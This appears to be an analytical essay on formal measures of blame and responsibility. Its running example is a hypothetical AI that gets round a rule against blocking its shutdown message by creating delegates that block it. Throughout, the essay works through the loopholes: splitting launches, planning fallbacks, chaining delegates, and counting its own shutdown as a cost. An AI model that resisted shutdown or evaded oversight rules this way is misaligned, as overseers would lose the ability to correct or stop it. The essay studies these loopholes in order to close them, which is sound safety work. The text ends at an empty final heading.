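# Blaming an AI for the joint outcome of the delegates it creates

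## How creating delegates can reduce an agent's measured blame

Courts and moral philosophers have long argued over how much to blame each agent when several contribute to a bad outcome. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have proposed formal measures for deciding this. Such a measure takes a description of the situation and gives a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how responsible an action was for the outcome or how much the agent is to blame for it. Artificial intelligence is part of the motivation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) argued in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* that AI agents acting with or for people will need a way to evaluate moral responsibility.

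An AI agent may launch copies of itself or start other programs and leave the work to them. Such an agent is a *creator*, and the agents that exist, or act as they do, because of it are its *delegates*. An *outsider* is an agent that contributes to the same outcome but that the creator neither built nor directed. If a measure scores each action separately by the difference it made, a creator may be able to bring about a forbidden outcome through delegates without any single action making much difference.

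*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) contains a small factory model in which an agent can build a second assembly line and put a sub-agent in charge of it. One agent design was indifferent about building a sub-agent that would not stop on command, while a revised design avoided building it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in long chains of delegation, where the person who gave the order is too far removed to audit the agent that finally acts. As a stop-gap, the paper suggests that at set points an agent must either assume full liability for everything downstream or halt and ask a human for fresh authority. By contrast, under the accountability weights in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026), an agent that fully delegates passes on its whole share of accountability.

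### The shutdown message

Suppose an AI's only rule is that it must not stop a shutdown message from arriving. Rules like this are part of the shutdown problem, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes as the task of designing agents that shut down on request in the relevant circumstances, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thorstad doubts that the usual arguments show the problem to be as dangerous as many fear.

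The AI in the example creates *n* delegates whose combined actions keep the message from arriving, but it does not interfere with the message itself. The way the delegates' contributions combine matters a great deal here, though their methods do not. The delegates are *redundant* if any one of them is enough to keep the message from arriving, and *divided* if it takes all of them.

Measuring an agent's blame requires a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that specify how some variables depend on others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) introduces the idea with a forest fire. Three variables record whether lightning struck, whether an arsonist dropped a match, and whether the forest burned, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, the fire variable equals the maximum of the other two. If the wood is so wet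 that it takes both, the fire variable equals the minimum. The equations work in only one direction, like assignments in a computer program, so a fire started some other way does not change whether the arsonist dropped a match.

Such a model lets us work out the effects of *interventions*. To find out what would have happened if the arsonist had kept the match, we replace the equation for the match with the value 0, leave the other equations unchanged and solve again. The shutdown example has the same two forms as the fire. Let Dᵢ be 1 if delegate *i* acts, and let B be 1 if the message fails to arrive. Then B = max(D₁, …, Dₙ) for redundant delegates and B = min(D₁, …, Dₙ) for divided delegates.

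The oldest way to identify causes in a model is the but-for test, a staple of legal reasoning. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) defines a but-for cause as an action, or a minimal set of actions, without which the outcome would not have occurred. Each divided delegate's action passes this test, because the message would have arrived without it. When the delegates are redundant, no single action passes, because the other delegates would still produce the outcome. The only but-for cause among their actions is the whole set of *n*, so a judge who looks at one action at a time will miss it.

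### Responsibility and blame by degrees

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) builds on a definition of causation under which an action can be a cause even if the outcome did not depend on it in the actual situation, provided the outcome would have depended on it after some other things had changed (further conditions exclude spurious causes). The paper grades causes by how many such changes are needed. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes that makes the outcome depend on the action, the action's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k*+1). An action that is not a cause has degree 0.

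The standard illustration is an election with eleven voters. Each voter on the winning side has responsibility 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other votes that must switch before that voter's own vote is decisive. If the winner takes it 6–5, each of the six is already decisive, so *k* = 0 and each has responsibility 1. If the winner takes it 11–0, five other voters must switch, so *k* = 5 and each of the eleven has responsibility 1/6. In a 1001–0 win, each voter has responsibility 1/501.

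Responsibility in this sense assumes that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define *blame* in terms of the agent's epistemic state before it acted, which consists of the situations it considered possible and a probability for each. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility over those situations. Suppose ten excellent marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the rest hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. The probabilities may be the agent's own or, as a lawyer would often insist, those it ought to have had.

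Chockler and Halpern did not intend either number to be a complete account of guilt. They deliberately leave out intentions and alternative courses of action, and they remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they call responsibility.

### The example computed

With redundant delegates, *n* − 1 others must drop out before any one of them is decisive, so each delegate's act has responsibility 1/*n*. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, applies the same arithmetic to an example without wrongdoing, in which a computer system answers one request with three grants when one would satisfy the specification. No grant passes the but-for test, and each has responsibility 1/3. With divided delegates, every act is decisive and has responsibility 1. If any *t* of the *n* delegates suffice and all *n* act, each act has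 responsibility 1/(*n* − *t* + 1). In the unanimous election, *n* = 11 and *t* = 6, so each vote has responsibility 1/6.

The creator's responsibility depends on how it launched the delegates. If a single action created all *n* of them, then without that action no delegate would exist and the message would arrive, so the action has responsibility 1 however many delegates there were. If the creator instead launched each delegate with a separate action, undoing one launch would leave *n* − 1 redundant delegates, and the message still would not arrive. Each launch then has the same responsibility as the delegate it produced.

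| Action | Redundant delegates | Divided delegates |
|---|---|---|
| One delegate's act | 1/*n* | 1 |
| A single action that creates all *n* | 1 | 1 |
| One of *n* separate creation actions | 1/*n* | 1 |

The creator intends and gets the same outcome in both of the lower rows. But a rule that forbids any action with responsibility above 0.2 rules out the single launch while permitting five separate launches of redundant delegates. To stay within a limit of 0.01, the creator needs a hundred such launches.

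The problem is worse when delegates may fail, because adding more of them can make the creator surer of the forbidden outcome while lowering the blame for each launch. Suppose each redundant delegate works with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the creator knows this. In every situation where the message fails to arrive, the launches whose delegates worked share a total responsibility of exactly 1. By symmetry, the degree of blame for each launch is the probability that the message fails to arrive, divided by *n*. With *q* = 1/2, one delegate stops the message 50% of the time, and the blame for its launch is 0.5. Two delegates stop it 75% of the time, and the blame is 0.375 per launch. Ten stop it 99.9% of the time, and the blame is about 0.1 per launch.

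Chockler and Halpern recommend that engineers use their measure to gauge fault tolerance, since a system is robust when no component has a high degree of responsibility for its working. If a creator builds a robust arrangement for keeping the message out, every part of it will therefore have a low degree of responsibility.

The 1/*n* figure depends on the model and fits delegates that act simultaneously. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit together and either is enough to break it, each child has responsibility 1/2. If Suzy's rock lands first, a finer model that records which rock hit can give Suzy's throw responsibility 1 and Billy's 0. (Suzy's figure returns to 1/2 if one refuses to consider the odd contingency in which Billy's accurate throw misses.) Similarly, finding out afterward which delegate acted first can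 make the creator fully responsible for launching it. But if the creator has no idea beforehand which of *n* delegates will be first, it is like the marksmen. One launch will turn out to have responsibility 1 and the rest 0, so the blame for each is again 1/*n*.

Using another measure doesn't help much either. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) sorts formal approaches to causal responsibility by whether they look for an agent that forced the outcome, was pivotal for it, or changed its probability. Measuring the change in probability gives an even smaller figure than 1/*n*. If ten delegates each have a 50% chance of causing the outcome, launching the last one raises the overall chance by only about 0.1 percentage points. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*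 (2023) uses forcing and being pivotal as yes-or-no tests. An agent is *actively* responsible if, given what it did, the others could not have prevented the outcome, and *passively* responsible if, given what the others did, it could have prevented the outcome itself. Redundant delegates are only actively responsible, and divided delegates only passively. If any two of three delegates are enough to cause the outcome and all three act, none is responsible in either sense. The paper acknowledges that both tests can fail when an outcome has more causes than it needs. It adds a third test, which all three delegates meet, of whether the agent belongs to a coalition whose actions guaranteed the outcome and would not have done so without that agent.

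Chockler and Halpern point out that under a standard principle of American tort law, a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. If Suzy and Billy break a bottle worth $100 and Billy is broke, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. Tort law does not use fractions here, which is a serious objection to using 1/*n* as a charge, even if it has merit as a measure of how critical an action was.

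### Two remedies

Adding up the scores of everything the creator did fixes the problem for redundant delegates but not for divided ones. The sum is *n* × 1/*n* = 1 for redundant delegates, as desired, but *n* for divided delegates, which has no meaning on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) gives a better way of counting. It uses a later definition of cause, under which a set of actions can be the cause, and scores an agent by *m*/*k*. Here *m* is the number of variables in the cause that the agent controls, and *k* is the number of variables in the cause plus any that must be held fixed to show that it is a cause. If there is a choice of causes, the agent gets the highest such fraction. When redundant delegates are launched separately, the cause is the set of all *n* launches. The creator controls all of them, so it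 scores *n*/*n* = 1.

That closes the gap in the simplest case, but the number of actions can still matter. If one outsider would also have kept the message out by itself, a creator that launched its delegates in a single action controls one of two variables and scores 1/2. Had it launched them separately, it would score *n*/(*n*+1), so it can now lower its score by bundling the launches instead of splitting them. Halpern acknowledges that there is not necessarily a right choice of variables, and regards it as a virtue of the approach that disputes about causes become disputes about models. This is a weakness in a rule that a capable agent will try to satisfy with as little effort as it can, because "one action" and "five actions" may describe the same conduct.

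One proposed remedy is therefore to judge the creator's whole *plan*, including what it would have done if an earlier step had failed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention in a footnote that a strategy covering a sequence of actions can replace an agent's single action without affecting their framework. This leaves a single choice to judge. If the creator had chosen a plan without delegates, the message would have arrived, so the plan has responsibility 1 for any *n*, in both the redundant and the divided case.

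Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, an agent can reduce its responsibility for an outcome by planning a fallback it never uses. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water and succeeds on the first. If the assassin's policy was to use only the first chance, the measure assigns responsibility 1 for the death. If the policy was also to use the second chance whenever the water was still clean, the measure assigns 1/2, although the same events occurred. A creator that launches one delegate and stands ready to launch a replacement would get the same reduction without ever making a second delegate. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a family of measures that exclude an agent's own fallback actions, so the assassin's responsibility is 1 under either policy.

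The other remedy is to judge the creator and its delegates as one group. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) define a group's blameworthiness by what its members could have brought about had they coordinated, allowing for the burden of coordinating. They then divide this blame among the members using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each member adds. Their definition covers agents that take one action each, and they leave sequences of actions to future work, so it fits poorly with a creator that acts mainly by launching delegates over time.

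Each remedy may assign responsibility too broadly. Suppose the creator launched a delegate to keep accounts, and an outsider later used those accounts, in a way nobody could have predicted, to stop the shutdown message. Without the creator's plan the message would have arrived, so the plan again has responsibility 1 on causal grounds alone. Only the step from responsibility to blame, which takes probabilities into account, can clear the creator, and the result then depends entirely on what the creator foresaw or should have foreseen.

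Friedenberg and Halpern require that a group's blameworthiness never fall when it gains members, since a larger group can always do whatever some part of it could have done. If a creator that launched no delegates is grouped with an outsider that stopped the message on its own, the pair is therefore at least as blameworthy as the outsider. The requirement is reasonable, but it means that the group measure cannot show that a group includes an agent that doesn't belong in it.

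## Blaming a group for what it could have prevented together

Friedenberg and Halpern's group measure extends Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *degree of blameworthiness*, which applies to single agents. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, the single-agent measure depends on what else the agent could have done, how much that would have helped, and what the agent would have had to sacrifice to do it.

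### One agent and its alternatives

Suppose an agent does *a* when it could have done *a*′, and φ is a bad outcome. The measure starts from how much likelier the outcome was under *a*:

δ(*a*, *a*′) = max(0, Pr(φ if *a*) − Pr(φ if *a*′))

The probabilities come from an epistemic state that describes the situation before the agent acts. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine an agent next to a lever. If it leaves the lever alone, six people die. If it pulls the lever, five of them still die, and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. For an agent that does nothing, δ is 0 for each of the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth. A better alternative therefore adds to the agent's blame for a death only if it would have made that death less likely.

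The second factor reduces the blame if the alternative would have been costly:

*db*(*a*, *a*′) = δ(*a*, *a*′) × (*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

Here *c* is the expected cost of an action, which may include effort, time, distress or danger, and *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action. If the alternative costs no more than what the agent did, the fraction is 1. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ = 1, but if *N* is barely above the cost of dying, the fraction and Bob's blameworthiness are both close to 0. A larger *N* gives cost less weight. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect *N* to vary with the situation and admit that choosing it is somewhat subjective.

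An agent usually has several alternatives, and its degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any of them gives. Suppose an action has no cost and leads to the outcome with probability 0.9. One alternative would have prevented the outcome at a cost of 80, and another would have cut its probability to 0.3 at a cost of 10. With *N* = 100, the first gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the second gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the agent's blameworthiness is 0.54. With *N* = 1,000, they give about 0.83 and 0.59, so its blameworthiness is about 0.83, and it is now to blame mainly for not choosing the first alternative.

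The formula depends only on the agent's expectations and options before it acts. Two creators with the same expectations and options get the same figure, even if one's delegates happen to succeed and the other's happen to fail.

### A hundred fishermen

The measure gives strange results when many agents contribute to an outcome. In Friedenberg and Halpern's version of the tragedy of the commons, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and if at least ten of them overfish this year, all the fish will die out. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, which would kill the fish whatever he does, so they all overfish. Each fisherman's δ is close to 0. A critic can't say that the fishermen should have had other beliefs, because they correctly predicted what happened.

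A fisherman's choice matters only if exactly nine of the other 99 overfish. Even if each of the others independently has only a 0.2 probability of overfishing, the chance that exactly nine do is about 0.0017. The figures for all 100 fishermen add up to 0.17, although the fish are almost certain to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call it "somewhat disconcerting" that a fisherman's blameworthiness can fall well below an equal share, here 0.01. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility gives a less extreme result, 1/91 for each fisherman if all 100 overfish.

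A creator that launches redundant delegates one at a time is in a fisherman's position at each launch. It can take its other launches as given and conclude that one more delegate makes hardly any difference, because the shutdown message will almost certainly fail to arrive anyway.

Philosophers and computer scientists call this kind of result a responsibility gap. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) applies the term to cases where agents break a rule but none counts as responsible, because no single agent could have prevented the violation. In its example, two factories have each accumulated 20 kg of a pollutant, and the gap arises in three of the four combinations of choices open to them.

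In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) objects to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach on similar grounds. If each member of a ten-man firing squad is sure that the others will shoot, no one's shot changes the probability of death, so nobody is responsible under their approach. Beckers's remedy still judges agents one at a time. An agent whose action caused the outcome is responsible if an alternative action would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. The degree of responsibility is the sum of these two differences in probability, with the second weighted by α.

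This remedy would cover a creator that launches its delegates separately, but the creator would still have an incentive to split the work. If it launches two or more redundant delegates that never fail, each launch makes no difference to the probability of the outcome but is certain to be a cause of it, so each launch's degree of responsibility is α. With only one delegate, the degree would be 1 + α. Beckers leaves the size of α open.

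Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating all the fishermen as a single agent. That agent could have limited its fishing, so its blameworthiness is close to 1. But this assumes the fishermen could have acted together, which may be false of people who have never met.

### Coordination and its cost

Friedenberg and Halpern make the group's blame depend on how hard it would have been to coordinate. A full treatment would need a model of every way the fishermen might have organised, such as lobbying politicians for a cap on catches or installing sensors to monitor what each fisherman takes. They think such a model may be impossible to write down, so they instead represent each attempt at coordination by the epistemic state it would have produced.

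Let *E*₁ be the actual probabilities, with nearly everyone likely to overfish. Installing sensors would have led to another state, *E*₂, in which fisherman *i* overfishes with some probability *p*ᵢ. Trying to coordinate can also have other effects, which *E*₂ can include. For example, a boat trip to give the fishermen a sense of social responsibility might also pollute the lake.

The cost of reaching *E*₂ depends on which agents try to reach it. For a subset *G* of the agents, *c*(*G*, *E*₂) is the expected cost of the cheapest coordination by which *G* could bring about *E*₂, plus the expected cost of what its members then do. A few powerful fishermen, for example, might be able to impose fines when the rest could not. If *G* has no feasible way to reach a state, the cost is infinite. An option counts as feasible even if the members would not have wanted to make the effort, so the fishermen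 could have lobbied even if they would have rejected lobbying as too expensive.

The rest follows the single-agent formula, with epistemic states in place of actions:

*gb*(*G*, *E*₁, *E*₂) = max(0, Pr₁(φ) − Pr₂(φ)) × (*N* − max(*c*(*G*, *E*₂) − *c*(*G*, *E*₁), 0)) / *N*

The group's blameworthiness is the maximum of this value over every *E*₂ that *G* could reach at finite cost. A group that could not have changed anything has blameworthiness 0. For a single agent that can choose freely among its actions, the definition reduces to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

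Suppose a system of fines would have cut the probability of losing the fish from 1 to 0.2. If setting it up would have cost the fishermen 10% of *N*, their blameworthiness is at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If no two of them speak the same language, so that setting it up would have cost 95% of *N*, the same system gives a lower bound of only 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.

The formula puts no limits on the cost function, so on its own it would allow a larger group to be less blameworthy than a smaller one. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore need their separate requirement that a group's blameworthiness never fall when it gains members.

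### A committee of seven

Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate the definition with a seven-member committee that needs four votes to pass a bill. Everyone agrees that the bill should pass, but members may have outside reasons to vote no, such as their constituents' opinions. Members 1 to 5 vote no, and the bill fails.

Member 1 believed beforehand that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any *n* members could apply social pressure, at a cost of 100 each, and raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5*n* percentage points. She would have changed her own vote for a further 2,000. Member 6 shares all her beliefs and costs but voted yes. The beliefs and costs of each of the remaining members differ from hers in one respect.

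| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's blameworthiness | Member's own blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Changing her own vote would cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Pressure adds only 3*n* points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | Pressure costs 150 per member | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | The others start at 40% | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The group's 0.390 can be reconstructed from the vote probabilities and the cost of pressure. With member 1 voting no, the bill needs four of the other six votes, and at 60% each it fails with probability 0.456. If all seven members apply pressure, the chance of each yes vote rises to 95%, and the probability of failure drops to 0.002. The difference is 0.453. Pressure from seven members costs 700, and *N* = 5,000 reproduces the published figures, so the cost factor is (5,000 − 700)/5,000 = 0.86. Multiplying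 0.453 by 0.86 gives 0.390.

Members 1 and 2 agree on the group's blameworthiness because its best option is for all seven to apply pressure without either of them changing her vote, so the cost of changing that vote doesn't affect the result. The cost does affect their individual blameworthiness, which averages what a member adds to groups of every size (the Shapley value). In a small group, few people can apply pressure, so a member's own vote is the most useful thing she can offer. Acting alone, member 1 would have a blameworthiness of 0.196 and member 2 would have 0.298, because the same change of vote would cost member 2 less.

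Member 3 thinks pressure is less effective, which lowers the group's blame but slightly raises her own, because her vote matters more when the group can do less by persuasion. For member 4, pressure is so burdensome that the best plan uses six people instead of seven. The full committee's blame then equals that of its best six, as Friedenberg and Halpern require for larger groups.

Member 5 expected the bill to fail. Given her beliefs, pressure from all seven would have raised the bill's chances by 0.651 instead of 0.453, so the group is more blameworthy. Her pessimism does not excuse her as it would excuse a fisherman who expects the worst, because pessimism about what others will do reduces blame only if the group could not have changed what they did. Friedenberg and Halpern note that the group would be less blameworthy if the others had been so unlikely to vote yes that pressure was hopeless.

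### A creator and its delegates

Friedenberg and Halpern's cost factor distinguishes a creator from unrelated agents that produce the same outcome, though they do not discuss agents that build other agents. Suppose ten AI systems from different companies each do something with a 50% chance of blocking a shutdown message that would otherwise get through. Together they block it 99.9% of the time. If the systems cannot communicate, and organising would have cost 95% of *N*, their group blameworthiness is only about 0.05.

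Now suppose one creator built all ten. For the message to arrive, the creator only had to leave them unbuilt or give them other work. The extra cost is close to 0, so the blameworthiness is 0.999. The difficulty of coordinating delegates does not excuse an agent that decided what they would do.

Adding delegates no longer reduces the creator's blame. If the delegates are redundant and each works half the time, the group's blame equals the probability of the outcome, so it rises from 0.5 for one delegate to 0.999 for ten, while the blame for each launch under Chockler and Halpern's definition falls. If the delegates are divided and never fail, the group's blame is 1 however many there are.

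The creator could have prevented the outcome without its delegates' cooperation by launching none of them. A group consisting of the creator alone therefore already has blameworthiness 0.999, and adding the delegates does not raise it. This value depends on comparing all the launches with none. If the creator launched its delegates separately, a judge can treat each launch as the act of a separate agent and put these agents in one group. An agent has little trouble coordinating with itself, so the cost of coordinating is again close to 0.

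This result depends on when the judge assesses how hard it would have been to prevent the outcome. The relevant time is before the creator built its delegates. A creator could build delegates that accept no further instructions and cannot contact each other. An hour after launch, getting them to stop might be as hard as organising fishermen who share no language. If the judge counted only what the creator and its delegates could have done from then on, the creator's own design choices would excuse it.

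The result also depends on what counts as a cost. If letting the message through means being shut down, an AI might count its own shutdown as a cost comparable to Bob's death. With *N* = 1,000 and a shutdown cost of 950, a creator that was certain to block the message would have blameworthiness 0.05. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of which variables count as costs partly to the modeller. The designers of a rule meant to keep an AI from resisting shutdown would have to make that choice themselves and exclude shutdown from the costs.

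An outsider can give the group an excuse that does not depend on coordination cost. If an outsider would have kept the message out 90% of the time, launching no delegates would have lowered the probability of the outcome only from almost 1 to 0.9, so the blameworthiness of the creator and its ten delegates is about 0.1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this kind of result. In one of their examples, a man votes for a candidate whom the army would have installed regardless. They think it reasonable that his blameworthiness is 0 if the army was certain to succeed, though they add that nobody could be certain of this. For a creator that acted in order to stop the message, the excuse looks much too generous. Adding the outsider to the group would raise the group's blameworthiness, but only if the creator could have coordinated with the outsider at a reasonable cost.

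### Time, beliefs and membership

Friedenberg and Halpern's definition allows each agent only one action, so it cannot directly represent a creator that launches a delegate, watches it fail and launches another. Their models also list the agents in advance, so a delegate must appear in the model, with its own action, even when the creator never builds it.

Later measures handle sequences of actions. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) assume that each agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in every state. They measure the blame of a subset of agents for poor performance by how much better the whole team would have done if that subset had followed its best joint policy while the others kept theirs. They find that blaming each agent only for what it could have improved alone can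 assign very little blame when the agents need to coordinate, as in the fishermen example.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) also evaluates strategies that cover every state. It defines the *attributable value* as the probability of the outcome under the agents' actual strategies, minus the lowest probability they could have achieved together. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. If both had braked, one would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6, leaving a 0.12 chance of a crash. The attributable value is therefore 0.88.

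Neither of these measures subtracts anything for the difficulty of coordinating. Fishermen with no common language would get the same total as fishermen who meet every morning, and ten unrelated AI systems would get the same total as a creator with ten delegates. This omits the part of Friedenberg and Halpern's definition that is most useful for judging a creator. The two ideas could be combined by letting *E*₂ be the state that a different set of policies would have produced, and subtracting from the group's total for the difficulty of adopting those policies.

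Friedenberg and Halpern also leave open whose beliefs and costs a judge should use. They doubt that a group has an epistemic state of its own, and allow either the view of one agent or society's view of what a reasonable agent would believe. This choice can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. In the committee example, the group's blameworthiness for one failed vote ranges from 0.157 to 0.560, depending on which member's position the judge adopts. If a creator thinks each of ten redundant delegates has a 1% chance of blocking the message, its blameworthiness is about 0.10 judged by its own beliefs. The figure rises to 0.999 if the judge instead uses the beliefs of a reasonable observer who would have put the chance at 50%. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) criticises earlier frameworks for failing to account for the level of knowledge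 expected of an agent. Friedenberg and Halpern's formula accepts such a standard as an input but does not determine what it should be.

Friedenberg and Halpern require that larger groups never have less blame. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) reports that three of its proposed measures violate this requirement. When one member of a group takes a risk and another member's action happens to make it harmless, these measures assign responsibility to the risk-taker but not to the group. The requirement gives the better result for a creator, because launching a reckless delegate should not become blameless when another delegate cancels its effects by luck. A safeguard that the creator could count on is different, because it would lower the probability of the harm.

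But the same requirement means the measure cannot rule anyone out of the group. The creator and its ten delegates have blameworthiness 0.999, and adding the company that supplies their electricity does not lower this figure. Some other test must therefore determine who belongs to the group. One such test is whether the agents' joint behaviour can be predicted by treating them as a single rational agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) makes this test precise.

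## Judging the creator's whole plan instead of its single actions

A judge who evaluates only the creator's plan can postpone deciding who belongs to the group, because there is only one agent's choice to assess. The judge treats the delegates as consequences of what the creator did, much as they would treat a timer or a fuse.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *db* takes the rise in the outcome's probability and discounts it for the cost of the alternative. It can be applied to a whole plan with almost no change. We replace the action *a* with the creator's policy π, which specifies what the creator does in every situation it could face, and replace *a*′ with another policy π′ that the creator could have adopted.

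The plan's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value of *db* over all the policies π′ that were open to the creator. A policy in this sense requires no forethought. An AI that decides on each launch as it comes still has one, because there is a fact about what it would do in each situation, so the measure applies to it too.

### Five launches

Suppose a creator launches five redundant delegates, each with an independent 0.5 chance of blocking the shutdown message, and nothing else can block it. The message gets through only if all five delegates fail, so the plan blocks it with probability 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.969. If launching nothing would have cost no more, the plan's blameworthiness is about 0.969.

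A judge could instead score the launches one at a time, holding the other four fixed. Any four delegates would still block the message with probability 0.938, so each launch adds only 0.031, and the five scores sum to 0.156. Alternatively, the judge could go through the launches in order and compare each one with stopping just before it. The first launch raises the probability of blocking the message from 0 to 0.5, the second from 0.5 to 0.75, and so on.

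| Launch | Added, with the other four fixed | Added, in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Total | 0.156 | 0.969 |

With the others fixed, a launch makes a difference only if its delegate works and the other four fail, so the total of 0.156 is the probability that exactly one delegate works. The cases in which two or more work have a combined probability of 0.813 but add nothing to the total, even though the creator's plan went best in those cases. The discrepancy grows with more delegates. With ten, the separate scores add up to less than 0.01, while the plan blocks the message 99.9% of the time.

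When the launches are counted in sequence, each one's addition to the probability starts where the previous one ended, so the total must equal the plan's figure. The two methods differ in how they treat the creator's own later acts. Holding the other launches fixed lets the creator excuse one launch by pointing to the rest, as a fisherman might point to the rest of the fleet. But unlike the fisherman, who doesn't decide what the fleet does, the creator decides on its later launches, so it can't use them to excuse the first.

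The sequential total is also right for divided delegates. If the outcome requires all five delegates and none fails, the first four launches add 0 and the fifth adds 1. But a limit on how much each launch can add would be easy to evade. A creator could launch fifty weak delegates, each with an independent 0.05 chance of blocking the message. No launch would add more than 0.05, yet together they would block the message with probability 0.92. The limit has to apply to the total, which means judging the whole plan.

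*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* constructs several measures by adding up such increases over an agent's successive choices. The simplest tracks the probability that the bad outcome would still happen if everyone behaved as well as possible from then on. For the five launches, it gives the sequence in the table, provided nobody learns whether any delegate works until the creator has launched them all.

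If the creator can watch each delegate and launches another only after a failure, its total score depends on luck. Each launch now adds 0.5, because each failure brings the probability back to 0. A creator whose first delegate succeeds scores 0.5, and one that needs five delegates to succeed scores 2.5. The average over all possible courses of events is again 0.969. The plan's blameworthiness is 0.969 however events turn out, because it depends only on what the creator could expect beforehand.

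One could object that persistence should matter. The same paper discusses whether a measure should treat two successive decisions by one agent as a single decision, using the example of a trained lifeguard who sees a stranger having a heart attack, hesitates, then reconsiders and walks on. Combining decisions seems harmless when someone decides to turn left and then decides how far to turn, but the lifeguard has arguably failed twice. One of the paper's measures gives the lifeguard 2 if the decisions count separately and 1 if they count as one. Plan-level blameworthiness can't reflect this difference, so a creator that launches five delegates with one command gets the same 0.969 as a creator that pauses after each launch, reconsiders and continues. Their plans are equally dangerous, but the second creator's conduct may be better evidence of what it wanted.

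### A policy to try again

In Triantafyllou and colleagues' example, the assassin poisoned the water on the first of two visits and would have done so on the second had it still been clean. If the judge imagines that the assassin left the water alone on the first visit, the assassin's policy leads to poisoning it on the second, and the victim dies anyway. To save the victim, the judge has to change both actions. The but-for test therefore gives the odd answer that the death was caused by a pair of actions, poisoning the water on the first visit and *not* poisoning it on the second.

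Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that the assassin left the water alone on the second visit only because it already contained poison. If the judge imagines clean water, the assassin faces a different decision. They therefore propose that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined course of events. The judge may still vary other actions as background conditions, but those actions are not part of the cause. Under this rule, the first poisoning alone caused the death.

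This problem is common in sequential play. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a card game between two teams of two players who followed simple fixed rules, then looked for the causes of one team's failure to win. In most games where the team had 12 actions in total, the but-for test wrongly counted three or more of them as parts of causes, and a standard definition of causation by Halpern and Pearl wrongly counted two or more.

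They start from Alechina and colleagues' fraction *m*/*k* to count an agent's participation across several actions, but leave the agent's own background actions out of *k* so an agent can't lower its score by planning fallbacks. If a creator is ready to launch up to five delegates, one after another, and succeeds with the first, it scores 1/(5 − 4) = 1 instead of 1/5.

They also replace the highest fraction with a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome, because an agent that figures in more causes had more power over it. This gives a creator another loophole. Suppose it launches one delegate, which blocks the message. The launch and the delegate's act are both causes, but the creator performed only the launch. With equal weights it scores (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, but it would have scored 1 for blocking the message itself. If each delegate launches the next in a chain of nine, and the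 last one blocks the message, the creator scores 1/10. The judge can prevent this by ignoring causes in which the creator took no part, since the definition allows different weights for each agent. But Triantafyllou and colleagues' guarantee covers only the agent's own actions, and a creator can always have a delegate act in its place.

Plan-level blameworthiness avoids both problems. If each attempt works half the time, a plan to try once has blameworthiness 0.5, and a plan to try once more if the first attempt fails has 0.75, whether or not the second attempt happens. Adding a fallback can only make the outcome more likely, so it never lowers the plan's blameworthiness. The blameworthiness is also the same whether the creator or a delegate carries out the fallback.

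### Comparing strategies

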